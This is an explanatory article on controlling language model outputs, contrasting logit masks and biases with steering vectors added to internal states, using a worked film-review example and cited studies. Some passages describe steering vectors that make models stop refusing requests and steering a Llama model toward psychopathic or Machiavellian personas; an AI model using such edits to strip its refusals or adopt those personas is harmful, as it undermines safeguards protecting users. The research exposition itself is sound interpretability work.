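# Controlling what a language model may say and what it wants to say: logit-level and representation-level control

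## How a language model chooses its next word

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes how likely each entry in a fixed list of words and word parts is to come next. To produce a chatbot's reply, a program repeatedly picks an entry, appends it to the text and runs the network again. There are two ways to control the reply without retraining the network. One is to change the scores the network outputs for the entries, for instance by striking out forbidden words. The other is to change the internal numbers from which the network computes those scores. The first is often described as filtering what the model may say, and the second as changing what it wants to say. Whether this description is fair depends a good deal on how the computation runs.

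### From text to a final state

The entries in the list are *tokens*, and the whole list, which may hold some 150,000 of them, is the model's vocabulary. Short common words are usually single tokens, while rarer words break into several. The model never scores a sentence as a whole. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, the probability of a text is a product with one factor per token:

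P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Every sentence therefore comes out of a series of single-token choices, and someone can interfere at each of them.

Most current language models compute these factors with a *transformer*, a network built as a stack of similar layers (GPT-3 has 96). The network first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one vector, or row of numbers, per token. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, the vector that the model carries from layer to layer at each token position. It holds a few hundred numbers in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its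 own. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do cancel what earlier ones added.

Each layer has a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time, and an attention part. Only the attention part moves information between positions. It consists of several *heads*. At each position, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses these weights to compute a weighted average of the values. It then multiplies this average by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Because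 a head cannot read later positions, information flows only forward through the text. When the model processes "was" in "The film was", its heads can copy information that lower layers wrote at the position of "film".

### From the final state to a word

To predict the next token, the model takes the residual stream at the last position after the top layer (the final state) and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix*, which has one column per token in the vocabulary. This produces a list of *logits*, one score per token. To compute a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the final state by the matching number in that token's column and adds up the products (*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, 2023). A token scores high when its column points in the same direction as the final state.

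Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities. If z(v) is the logit of token v, then

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The exponential makes each score positive, and the division makes them add up to one.

To work through the whole step by hand, suppose a model has a vocabulary of only four words and a final state of only two numbers. The first number is valence (how favourable the coming word is) and the second is intensity. After "The film was", the model's layers produce the state (−1, 0.5), which is unfavourable and moderately intense.

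| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 1) | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.07 |
| fine | (1, 0) | −1 + 0 = −1 | 0.05 |
| bad | (−1, 0) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.33 |
| awful | (−1, 1) | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.55 |

Because the final state is a sum and the unembedding step is linear, each logit is also a sum. Ferrando and colleagues write it with one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the embedding. These terms show how much each part of the network raised or lowered each word's logit. For example, if one head had contributed (−0.4, 0.2) to the state above, it would have raised the logit of "awful" by 0.6 and lowered that of "good" by 0.2.

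Unlike the example, real models normalise the final state, which rescales it, before they apply the unembedding matrix, and single coordinates in a real residual stream have no labels. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that acts on it, would not change the model's behaviour, so researchers look for directions rather than individual numbers. They do find something like the example's two axes. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) fitted a sentiment direction to toy film reviews by several methods, and the resulting directions were nearly parallel. However, one direction may not be enough. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) warns that a direction fitted to positive and negative labels mixes up pleasantness with arousal, which is how calm or intense the text is.

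The two-number state is only a teaching device, but it has reasonable empirical support, which is stronger for valence than for arousal. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found representations of emotion concepts inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the main axis among them correlated with valence at r = 0.81. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) repeated the analysis on two open models and found peak correlations of 0.83 and 0.76. The correlation for arousal was 0.66 in Claude. In the open models, it was at most 0.21 with one set of stories and at least 0.43 with another. Much of this work also measures the middle layers rather than the final state. *Nine Emotion Centroids*, for example, takes its valence reading from block 20 of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

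The network outputs a probability for each token, and an ordinary program then *samples* from them. It draws one token at random, so "awful" comes up in slightly more than half of all runs. The program can instead always take the top-scoring token, which here is "awful". Operators often adjust the distribution before the draw. A *temperature* divides all logits by a constant, and a constant below one shifts probability toward the leading tokens. *Top-p* sampling keeps just enough of the most probable tokens to reach a total probability of p and discards the rest. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, generated text from two Llama models with a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95. In the film example, that temperature raises the probability of "awful" from 0.55 to 0.60. The top-p rule then drops "fine", because the other three words already cover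 0.97 of the probability.

The program feeds the token it draws back into the model as the input at the next position. The model embeds the token, runs it through the same layers and computes a new set of logits, from which the program draws again. This repeats until the program draws a token that marks the end of the output.

### What later positions can read

At the next position, the attention heads need the keys and values of all earlier positions. The program stores these vectors to avoid recomputing them for every new token. This store is the *cached state*, which engineers call the KV cache. The model computes the vectors for each layer and position by multiplying the residual stream there by fixed matrices (*InfoFlow KV*, 2026).

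The model first processes the whole prompt and fills the cache for it. (Engineers call this phase "prefill". In work on controlling models the same word usually means text that someone else places at the start of the model's reply.) From then on it advances one token at a time. Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefillShare*, write each step as a function with two inputs and two outputs:

(next token, new cache entry) = F(previous token, cache so far)

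Information from earlier steps thus reaches the current step through two channels, the token that the program has just drawn and the cache, which can hold far more. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) calculates that a token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits. In a Llama-style model with 70 billion parameters, the cache takes up roughly 320 KiB per token, according to Li, Wang and Chen (2026) in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*. This is about 2.6 million bits, based on 80 layers with eight key-value heads each, 128 numbers in each key and 128 in each value, and two bytes per number.

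These figures measure storage space, not information. As long as nobody interferes with the model, the text and the weights determine its cache, so anyone who has both can recompute it. Servers rely on this when they let requests with the same opening share one stored copy of the cache for that opening, as Li and colleagues describe. If someone edits the model's internal states, the cache then holds something that the text alone would not have produced, and every later position can read it.

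Each layer computes the keys and values for "was" as the model processes it, so its cache entry is complete before the program draws the next word. If someone strikes out every option except "good", that entry stays exactly as it would have been before "awful". When the model processes "good", its heads can still read the states that had led towards "awful". Each layer computes its keys and values from the state that enters it, as the attention equations in Ferrando and colleagues show. The state that leaves the top layer, here the pair (−1, 0.5), enters no further layer, so it has no keys or values. The program multiplies it by the unembedding matrix and then discards it, so later positions can read only the states below it.

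### Where an intervention can act

*Representation-level control* is any change to the model's internal activations before it computes the logits. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, note that most such methods add a scaled vector, called a steering vector, to the activations. The effect of this edit spreads through the remaining layers at the same position and into later tokens. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, call these two directions vertical and horizontal. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) describes a setting that edits states only while the model processes the prompt, though the altered cache of keys and values can still affect the text that follows. Belitsky and colleagues edit the cached keys and values directly, once, before the reply begins, rather than editing the residual stream.

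*Logit-level control* is any change to the scores or probabilities of the next tokens after the model has computed them. An and colleagues, for instance, add a constant to the logits of selected tokens just before the softmax. Adding b to a token's logit has the same effect as multiplying its probability by exp(b) after the softmax and then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one, because exp(z + b) equals exp(z) × exp(b). In the film example, adding 2 to the logit of "good" raises it to 1.5, level with "awful", and both words end up with a probability of 0.37. Multiplying the original probability of "good", 0.07, by exp(2), about 7.4, and rescaling also gives 0.37. A mask, the extreme case, forbids a token outright by multiplying its probability by zero or setting its logit to minus infinity. The order of operations matters for the equivalence, since a temperature of 0.8 applied after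 the edit turns an added 2 into 2.5. Ordinary sampling settings such as temperature and top-p also fit the definition, as mild forms of logit-level control.

A filter can also block or replace the finished text, or a program can generate several candidates and keep the best. *ERGO* (2025) counts this reranking, along with edits to activations and logits, among the ways to control a model without changing its weights. Prompting changes the input tokens, and training changes the weights that every step uses. An activation edit leaves the weights unchanged, and *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) notes that removing the edit restores the original model.

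| Place of the edit | What it changes at once | What later positions receive |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream below the top layer | the remaining layers, then the logits | the sampled token and altered cache entries |
| Final state | the logits | the sampled token |
| Logits or probabilities | the chance of each token | the sampled token |
| Finished text | what the reader sees | nothing, unless the edited text returns as context |

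The last column shows why the site of an intervention might matter for more than the next word. Two people can each make the model write "The film was good", one by changing the scores and the other by changing the states in the middle layers. The text is then the same, but the cached states differ. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered models over a short span starting at the final token of the prompt, sometimes over that token alone, and often kept much of the behavioural effect of steering throughout the reply. They suggest two possible carriers of the effect: the edited states, which later tokens attend to, and the changed words, which become part of the context. They leave open which is responsible. Logit-level control can also change the words, so a lasting effect on the text does not show that only the second person has changed anything that could be called intent.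 This leaves open whether the site of an intervention determines if it changes what the model wants to say or only what it may say.

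## Logit-level control: masking and reweighting words

The program that draws the next token can change the logits with a mask, which rules out some tokens, or a bias, which makes tokens more or less likely without ruling any out.

### The mask and the bias

Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, write the mask as a list of numbers m that the program adds to the logits. If A is the set of permitted tokens, then

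m(v) = 0 if v is in A, and −∞ otherwise

P′(v) = exp(z(v) + m(v)) / Σ exp(z(u) + m(u))

Since exp(−∞) is zero, a forbidden token gets zero probability and adds nothing to the softmax sum. The permitted tokens' probabilities sum to one and keep the same proportions as before.

A soft bias adds a finite number b to the logit of a token v. Its effect is easiest to see in the token's odds, the probability that the program draws v divided by the probability that it draws something else. The softmax gives

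P(v) / (1 − P(v)) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

where the sum now runs over every token except v. Adding b to z(v) multiplies the numerator by exp(b) and leaves the sum alone, so it multiplies the odds by exp(b), whatever they were. A bias of −2 divides the odds by about 7.4.

In the film example, these edits to the logits after "The film was" give the following probabilities:

| Token | No edit | Bias of −2 on "awful" | Mask on "awful" | Mask on "awful" and "bad" |
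|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| fine | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| bad | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0 |
| awful | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |

When the operator bans "awful", the probability of "bad" rises from 0.33 to 0.74, so the most likely verdict is still negative. "Bad" is still about 4.5 times as likely as "good", as it was before the ban. The ban does not change the internal state (−1, 0.5), which points towards "bad" almost as strongly as towards "awful". To get a favourable verdict every time, the operator has to ban both negative words.

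A finite bias can make a token very unlikely, but the program may still draw it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore use masks in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*. They study generated code that refers to things that do not exist, such as invented database columns. When the model could write any name, all 90 database queries in one set contained an invented column. A mask that admits only the names in the database makes this error impossible. Zhang and colleagues stress that such guarantees concern what the program can emit, not what the model prefers. The choice among the real columns still depends on the model's own probabilities.

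### What takes a banned word's place

Banning a word is harder than banning a token, because many words and all phrases span several tokens. If a program forbids the first token of a phrase, it also blocks harmless text that begins the same way. *Antislop* (2025) describes a sampler that suppresses clichés and avoids this problem by waiting until the model has written the whole phrase. The sampler then goes back to the phrase's first token, multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), and draws again. The operator sets s between 0 and 1. Since 10^(−10s) is about exp(−23s), this is the same as adding about −23s to the token's logit. If the sampler draws the same token again, it keeps the phrase.

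The film example suggests that a model that cannot use its most likely word will use a near neighbour, and translation researchers have exploited this. *ParaBank* (2019) produced paraphrases on a large scale by giving a translation system lists of words that its output had to include or avoid. Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, give the example of "He dodged the ball". If the program bans "dodge" and translates the source again, the system should produce something like "He avoided the ball".

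Jon and colleagues measured how such bans affect the quality of translation from English to Czech. They translated each sentence once, put nearly every content word of the result on a banned list, and translated again with a penalty on the logits of those words. They scored quality with BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations. With a penalty of 0.5, 73% of the banned words still appeared, and BLEU fell only from 46.5 to 46.0. With a penalty of 3, 30% still appeared, and BLEU fell to 26.8. Some bans failed because the system produced another grammatical form of the same word. Training it on word stems made this less common but did not eliminate it.

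Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, tested word bans in recent language models with the game of Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using five closely related ones. On 194 Italian cards, only 34% of the descriptions by Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, followed the rules when it wasn't told them. An instruction in the prompt raised this to 91%. Masking the forbidden words and their relatives raised it to 98.5%, and nearly all the remaining failures were descriptions that contained the answer itself. Steering the model's internal states away from the forbidden concepts reached only 56%.

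By one measure, the ban removed the forbidden words without making the descriptions less informative about the target word. Candussio and colleagues gave the descriptions to language models and checked whether the first token of the target was among the ten most probable guesses. With Gemma guessing, the rate was 17% for a mask that waits for a complete forbidden word and then backtracks, against 11% for prompting. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it was 9% against 4%. The researchers suggest that the mask pushes the model towards less obvious but more precise paraphrases. However, they did not count synonyms, and all these rates are low, so the support for substitution is indirect.

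### Masking each step and conditioning on the whole text

The masks described so far apply to one word at a time, but many constraints apply to a whole text, such as the requirement that it be valid computer code. A program can enforce such a constraint in two ways, which give different results.

The simpler way is to let the model write freely, discard every text that breaks the rule, and keep the first one that passes. This is rejection sampling, and it is a filter in the ordinary sense. It *conditions* the model on the constraint, which means that every permitted text keeps its probability relative to every other permitted text:

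P(text | constraint) = P(text) / (total probability of all permitted texts)

If permitted texts are rare, resampling until one appears takes too many attempts. Most systems therefore mask, at each step, every token that would make a permitted text impossible. The output then always satisfies the rule, but the probabilities of the permitted texts differ from those under resampling.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with five-bit strings. The rule permits 00000 and all 16 strings that begin with 1, for a total of 17. The model picks 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step, so it writes each of the 32 possible strings with probability 1/32. Conditioning on the rule gives each permitted string probability 1/17.

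Under masking, both 0 and 1 are allowed as the first bit, since each can begin a permitted string. The mask therefore has no effect on the first bit, and the program draws 0 with probability 1/2. After a 0, the mask forces the remaining four bits to be 0. The string 00000 therefore comes out with probability 1/2, more than eight times what it should be. Each of the other sixteen strings gets 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32.

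The mistake happens at the first bit, where the mask did nothing. An unconstrained model that starts with 0 goes on to produce a permitted string only once in 16 attempts, while one that starts with 1 always does. To condition correctly, the program has to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, left alone, would go on to satisfy the rule:

P(next token | constraint) ∝ P(next token) × P(constraint satisfied | text so far, next token)

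For the first bit, this gives 1/2 × 1/16 for 0 and 1/2 × 1 for 1. After rescaling, these become 1/17 and 16/17.

The gap also appears in models that are not uniform. In an example from Alpay and Senturk, the only permitted texts are "a" and "ba", and the model starts with "b" 40% of the time but follows it with "a" in only 1% of those cases. About 6% of the permitted texts that the model would write without masking are "ba", but masking raises that share to 40%.

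Özgü and colleagues point out that even exact conditioning requires no change to the model's internal states, because the correct factor multiplies output probabilities. Computing this factor exactly is infeasible for real models because it depends on every possible continuation, so they trained a small model to estimate it from the candidate token and the state of the parser, the program that tracks where the text stands in the grammar. Averaged over their test grammars, this brought the output four to five times closer to the conditioned distribution than masking did, as measured by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one distribution is from another. Their method took at most 1.25 times as long as masking.

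### When the permitted tokens are improbable

How much a mask distorts a single step depends on how much probability the model had already given to the permitted tokens. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call this quantity the *feasible mass*:

α = Σ P(v), summed over the permitted tokens v

They show that the KL divergence between the masked distribution and the original one is exactly log(1/α), where α is the probability the original model gives to permitted tokens. In the film example, banning "awful" reduces α to 0.45 and gives a divergence of 0.8. Banning "bad" as well reduces α to 0.12 and raises the divergence to 2.1. If the model already gives all its probability to permitted tokens, the mask has no effect.

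Over a whole text, the masked probability equals the model's own probability divided by the product of the feasible masses along the way. In the five-bit example, the feasible mass on the path to 00000 is 1 at the first bit and 1/2 at each of the other four, so the product is 1/16, and 1/32 divided by 1/16 is 1/2. On the other paths the feasible mass is always 1, so those strings keep their original probability of 1/32. Masking therefore raises the probability of texts that pass through steps where the model gave the allowed words little probability. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) sketches how this could reverse a meaning. A model gives most of its probability to "great" and "huge", which the grammar forbids. The program picks the most probable of the unlikely words that remain, "real", and ends up with "real disaster" where "major success" would have been correct.

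Reddy and colleagues tested the cost on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with six models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Programs that use a model's answer often need it in JSON, a data format with braces, quotation marks and named fields. Reddy and colleagues first asked each problem plainly, then described the format in the prompt, and finally also enforced it with a mask. They scored only whether the answer was correct:

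| Model | Plain prompt | Format in the prompt | Format in the prompt, plus mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% |

Describing the format lowered scores by at most 5 points. The mask lowered them by another 9 to 28 points, although it never blocked a correct answer as such.

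Their remedy is to let the model write an unconstrained draft first, then apply the mask with the draft in context. Once the draft contains a solution, the model assigns the required format higher probability. Feasible mass and accuracy rose in all six models. For the 14-billion-parameter model, feasible mass rose from 0.79 to 0.87 and accuracy from 46.0% to 57.2% in the run that recorded both. Across sampled drafts, total log feasible mass correlated with correctness at 0.71.

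This fits the idea that low feasible mass causes the damage, but does not prove it, because a draft also gives the model room to work through the problem. Reddy and colleagues addressed part of this by giving both methods the same total number of tokens, and drafting still scored 3 to 9 points higher in the three models they tried. They also report that models with larger gains in feasible mass have larger gains in accuracy, but their figures do not support this. The 1-billion-parameter model had by far the largest rise in feasible mass, from 0.46 to 0.82, but gained only 6 points of accuracy, tied for the smallest gain among the six models.

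Masks can also help when they exclude the model's typical errors. Zhang and colleagues report that their masks raised the share of database queries with the right result from 76% to 100%. These masks removed wrong names where the model would have used them, whereas the JSON mask mainly forced punctuation and field names.

### Steering style with word statistics

A bias can also favour words, which allows control over style. Most early methods computed the bias using additional trained models. An and colleagues describe three such methods from 2021. GeDi used a second language model to estimate how strongly each candidate token indicated the desired class of text. FUDGE trained a classifier to predict from unfinished text whether the finished text would have the desired property. DExperts added the difference between the logits of two models, one trained on wanted text and one on unwanted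 text.

An and colleagues replaced the trained models with a table of word statistics, in a method they call SWAI. To build the table for elementary English, they count how often each token occurs in elementary texts, c(v), and in texts of the other levels, c′(v). The score is a difference of log-odds:

s(v) = log[(c(v) + a(v)) / (N + a₀ − c(v) − a(v))] − log[(c′(v) + a(v)) / (N′ + a₀ − c′(v) − a(v))]

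N and N′ are the total token counts of the two collections. The term a(v) is a small smoothing value, set to 1% of the token's combined count (with a minimum of 0.01), and a₀ is the sum of these values over the vocabulary. A positive score means that the token is typical of elementary texts. Since rare tokens can get extreme scores by chance, An and colleagues divide s(v) by its estimated standard error:

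√(1/(c(v) + a(v)) + 1/(c′(v) + a(v)))

At each step, the program takes the 100 tokens with the highest logits, picks the 50 with the best table scores and adds 1.5 to their logits. This multiplies the probability of each favoured token relative to any unfavoured one by exp(1.5), or about 4.5, and leaves the relative probabilities of the favoured tokens unchanged. The text usually stays fluent because the program only promotes tokens already in the model's top 100.

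In the main experiment, Llama models rewrote news articles at an elementary, intermediate or advanced reading level. GPT-4o then judged the level of each text. Accuracy is the share of texts it placed at the intended level, and guessing would give about 33%.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1% | 28.9% |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 37.7% |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 15.6% |
| SWAI | 84.5% | 71.1% |

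The gain does not seem to depend on the judge. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, as the judge, the larger Llama's accuracy was 85.2%. Three human annotators recognised the intended level less often, in 78% of elementary, 63% of intermediate and 73% of advanced texts, but still far above chance.

An and colleagues also corrupted the table while keeping everything else fixed. When they shuffled the scores among the tokens, reading-level accuracy fell by 28 to 46 points. When they used the table for advanced texts to generate elementary ones, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. The effect therefore comes from which words the program favours. Accuracy also depended on the size of the bias. It was 64.7% with a bias of 1.0, peaked at 1.5, and declined at 2.0 and 2.5.

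The comparison with prompting is limited because An and colleagues tested only base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Such a model may well ignore a request for an elementary style, and prompting performed close to chance in this experiment. The results show that a simple bias can control reading level in a base model, but not whether it would work better than a well-worded request to a chat model, which is trained to follow instructions.

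Word-level biases can also affect sentence length. In the table for elementary texts, the full stop has the second-highest score, after "people", and favouring it produces shorter sentences. For advanced texts, the comma and "which" rank near the top, and favouring commas allows longer sentences.

### Forced tokens become input

An edit to the logits leaves the internal state at its own step untouched, but the token that the program draws becomes input at the next step. If the edit changes which token that is, it changes every later state. Suppose an operator bans both negative words and the program draws "good". The cached states that had led towards "awful" are still there, but the model now processes "The film was good", and it computes all further probabilities from a text that praises the film. It may give reasons for the praise or continue with "but". (Whether a model later disowns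 a word that someone else chose for it is a separate question.)

Reddy and colleagues give an example in which this re-entry seems to alter an answer. They asked a model for x in 3(2x − 1) = 81 and forced the reply to begin with the opening of a JSON object and the field name "answer". The format permits any text as the answer, so the mask does not favour one number over another at that point. The model nevertheless gave 27, the value of 2x − 1, with a probability of 0.46. When it could write a free draft first, it gave the correct answer, 14, with a probability close to 1. Reddy and colleagues argue that the model would rarely have written the forced opening itself, and that this opening shifts its later probabilities.

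The forced opening also left the model no room to work out the answer. This is a simpler explanation, but a further test suggests that it is incomplete. In that test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reasoned freely, and the mask was applied only when it stated its answer. Accuracy on MATH500 still fell from 63.2% to 51.2%. When a second model of the same size converted the first model's unmasked answer into JSON, accuracy was 62.6%.

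SWAI may also depend on re-entry. An and colleagues marked the tokens that ranked first only because of the bias. In an advanced text about the Amazon, these included "exploitation", "prosperity" and "inhabitants". Once such words are in the text, the model tends to continue in the same register, so these words may account for part of SWAI's effect. The experiments do not separate this influence from the direct effect of the bias at each step.

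"Only filtering" therefore describes logit-level control exactly at a single step, where a mask removes some options and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. The description does not hold for a whole text masked token by token, because the mask changes the relative probabilities of complete texts, as with the five-bit strings, and the forced tokens change the states from which the model computes everything that follows. The unmasked model would still pass through the same states if it drew the same tokens after the same prompt.

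## Representation-level control: editing internal states

Representation-level control changes the model's internal states, whereas a mask or a bias changes only the scores computed from them. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into two steps. The researcher first finds how the model represents a concept, then uses that knowledge to shift the model's states on new inputs. Most methods do both with a steering vector.

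### Making and adding a steering vector

To build a vector for favourable judgement, a researcher collects two sets of prompts, one that leads the model towards favourable text and one that leads it towards unfavourable text. The researcher runs the model on both sets, records the residual stream h at one layer, averages it over each set and subtracts:

v = (mean of h over positive prompts) − (mean of h over negative prompts)

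Subtracting one average from the other roughly cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as topic and format. In the film example, if the states average (1.2, 0.5) on favourable reviews and (−0.8, 0.5) on unfavourable ones, the difference is v = (2, 0), a change in valence alone.

The sets of contrasting examples can be small. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) built vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour, they wrote five positive and five negative prompts, paired each prompt with 20 questions, and recorded the states at layer 15. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) generated a larger set of 500 texts that express a concept and 500 contrasting texts, then averaged the states over all the tokens in each text.

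To steer the model, a program adds the vector at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here α is the strength of the edit (not the feasible mass of the previous section), and a negative α pushes the model away from the concept. The program also needs a set of positions to edit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues edit every position in the prompt, while others edit only the reply or both the prompt and the reply.

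Too large an α makes the text incoherent. Bas and Novak found that as α increased, the steered trait grew stronger, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Over all trials, coherence averaged 49 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Steering worked about as well as prompting for personality traits (91 against 88 out of 100) but much worse for imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51 against 89). Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can strengthen a disposition the model already has but is poor at supplying knowledge.

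A program can also remove a direction instead of adding one, by subtracting the part of the state that lies along v:

h′ = h − [(h · v) / (v · v)] v

Removing valence from the film state (−1, 0.5) leaves (0, 0.5), which gives "good" and "awful" the same probability, 0.31. A program can also add the steering vector only for certain kinds of request. According to Wehner and colleagues, one advantage of the method is that an operator can switch the edit on or off, or change its strength, for each request.

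### The direct and the indirect path

Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the steered logits in a form that separates two effects of the edit:

logits(α) = LN(h + αv + R(α)) Wᵀ

In this formula, h is the original state at the edited layer, R(α) is the sum of everything that later layers add, LN is the final normalisation, and W holds the unembedding vectors.

The term αv is the *direct path*. The residual stream carries the vector to the top unchanged, and the unembedding matrix turns it into a change in each token's logit. Apart from the rescaling by LN, this change is the same in every context, so the direct path works like a fixed logit bias. (An edit after the last layer has no other path.) With v = (2, 0) and α = 1, it adds 2 to the logits of "good" and "fine" and subtracts 2 from those of "bad" and "awful". The film state becomes (1, 0.5), and the probabilities swap:

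| Token | Original state (−1, 0.5) | Steered state (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| fine | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| bad | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| awful | 0.55 | 0.07 |

The *indirect path* is the change from R(0) to R(α). Later layers take the edited state as input, so their outputs may change, and the altered cache carries the edit to later positions.

Suppose the edit acts on a middle layer at "was", and a few words later, after "I would", the model chooses between "recommend" and "avoid". One attention head attends to "was", adds the valence stored there to the logit of "recommend", and subtracts it from the logit of "avoid". Editing the valence from −1 to 1 then changes the adjective and also raises the probability of "recommend" from 0.12 to 0.88.

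If an operator instead masks "bad" and "awful", the adjective is also favourable, but this head still reads a valence of −1 at "was" and still promotes "avoid". In a real model, other heads would read the word "good", so the result would depend on how much each source contributes. The indirect path can also respond to context. If the prompt mentioned that the reader collects terrible films, later layers could turn the same high valence into advice to avoid this one, which a fixed bias could not do.

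Real models have many such routes. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) notes that editing the residual stream changes queries, keys, values and feed-forward outputs together. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) measured which of these matter, using vectors that make a model refuse requests or stop refusing them. In three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, they estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the change in the next word. They then steered the models but reset most connections to their unsteered values. Leaving 8 to 11% of the connections steered preserved 85% of the effect, while leaving a random set twice that size preserved less than 10%.

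The most important connections led into the attention values, the feed-forward blocks and the unembedding step, and almost none led into queries or keys. When Cheng and colleagues froze all the attention weights at their unsteered values, steering performance dropped by only 8.83%. The refusal vector therefore mainly changes what information the heads copy, rather than which tokens they attend to. Similarly, the head in the film example attends to "was" in both cases but copies a different valence from it.

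Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, experimentally separated the direct and indirect paths. They trained vectors that raise a model's accuracy in mathematics and studied one added just before the final layer. When the vector bypassed the whole final layer, leaving only the direct path, part of the gain disappeared. When it bypassed only that layer's attention part, over half of the gain survived in a Qwen model and about 70% in a Llama model. Both paths therefore contributed, and much of the indirect effect ran through the feed-forward part.

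The model's own components can also affect logits indirectly. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) reports that some late attention heads in a Gemma model contributed nothing directly to the logits studied, but removing them changed those logits through later feed-forward blocks. Splitting a logit into one term per component, as in the film example, can therefore understate a component's effect.

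The balance between the paths depends on the steering strength α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that R(α) stays bounded, because each layer normalises its input, while αv keeps growing. At very large strengths the direct path dominates, so the logits depend only on v and the model favours the same words whatever the prompt. With a vector for joy at a strength of 200, the most probable tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". Later layers can still respond to the text only if the edit is moderate.

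### Steering as a change in prior odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a common account of steering and prompting. They treat the model as if it were inferring which concept c applies to the text x, for instance which persona it should adopt. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a concept are the prior log-odds, which hold before any evidence, plus a term for the evidence. In their account, examples in the prompt supply the evidence and steering shifts the prior:

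log [P(c | x) / (1 − P(c | x))] = b + aα + γN^(1−d)

The constant b is the log-odds without steering or examples. Each unit of steering strength adds a to the log-odds. The prompt contains N examples, and γ sets how much evidence they provide. The exponent contains a discount d between 0 and 1, so each further example counts for less than the one before.

The steering term follows from the assumption that the log-odds of a concept c are a linear function of the model's state h, w · h + k. Adding αv to the state then adds α(w · v) to the log-odds. This amount is the same for every text, so Bigelow and colleagues assign it to the prior and not to the evidence.

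The formula also predicts how many examples it takes to tip the model towards the concept:

N* = [−(b + aα) / γ]^(1/(1−d))

With invented values of b = −4, γ = 1 and d = 0.5, an unsteered model needs 16 examples. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, it needs four. A small change in steering strength can therefore change behaviour a lot when the model is close to the tipping point.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this on five personas that Llama 3.1 8B rarely adopts by itself: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, they asked the model whether it would say each of 1,000 statements, and it had to answer "Yes" or "No". The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that matched the persona. The researchers steered with difference-of-means vectors at many strengths and fitted the constants a, b, γ and d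 to the average probability of a matching answer.

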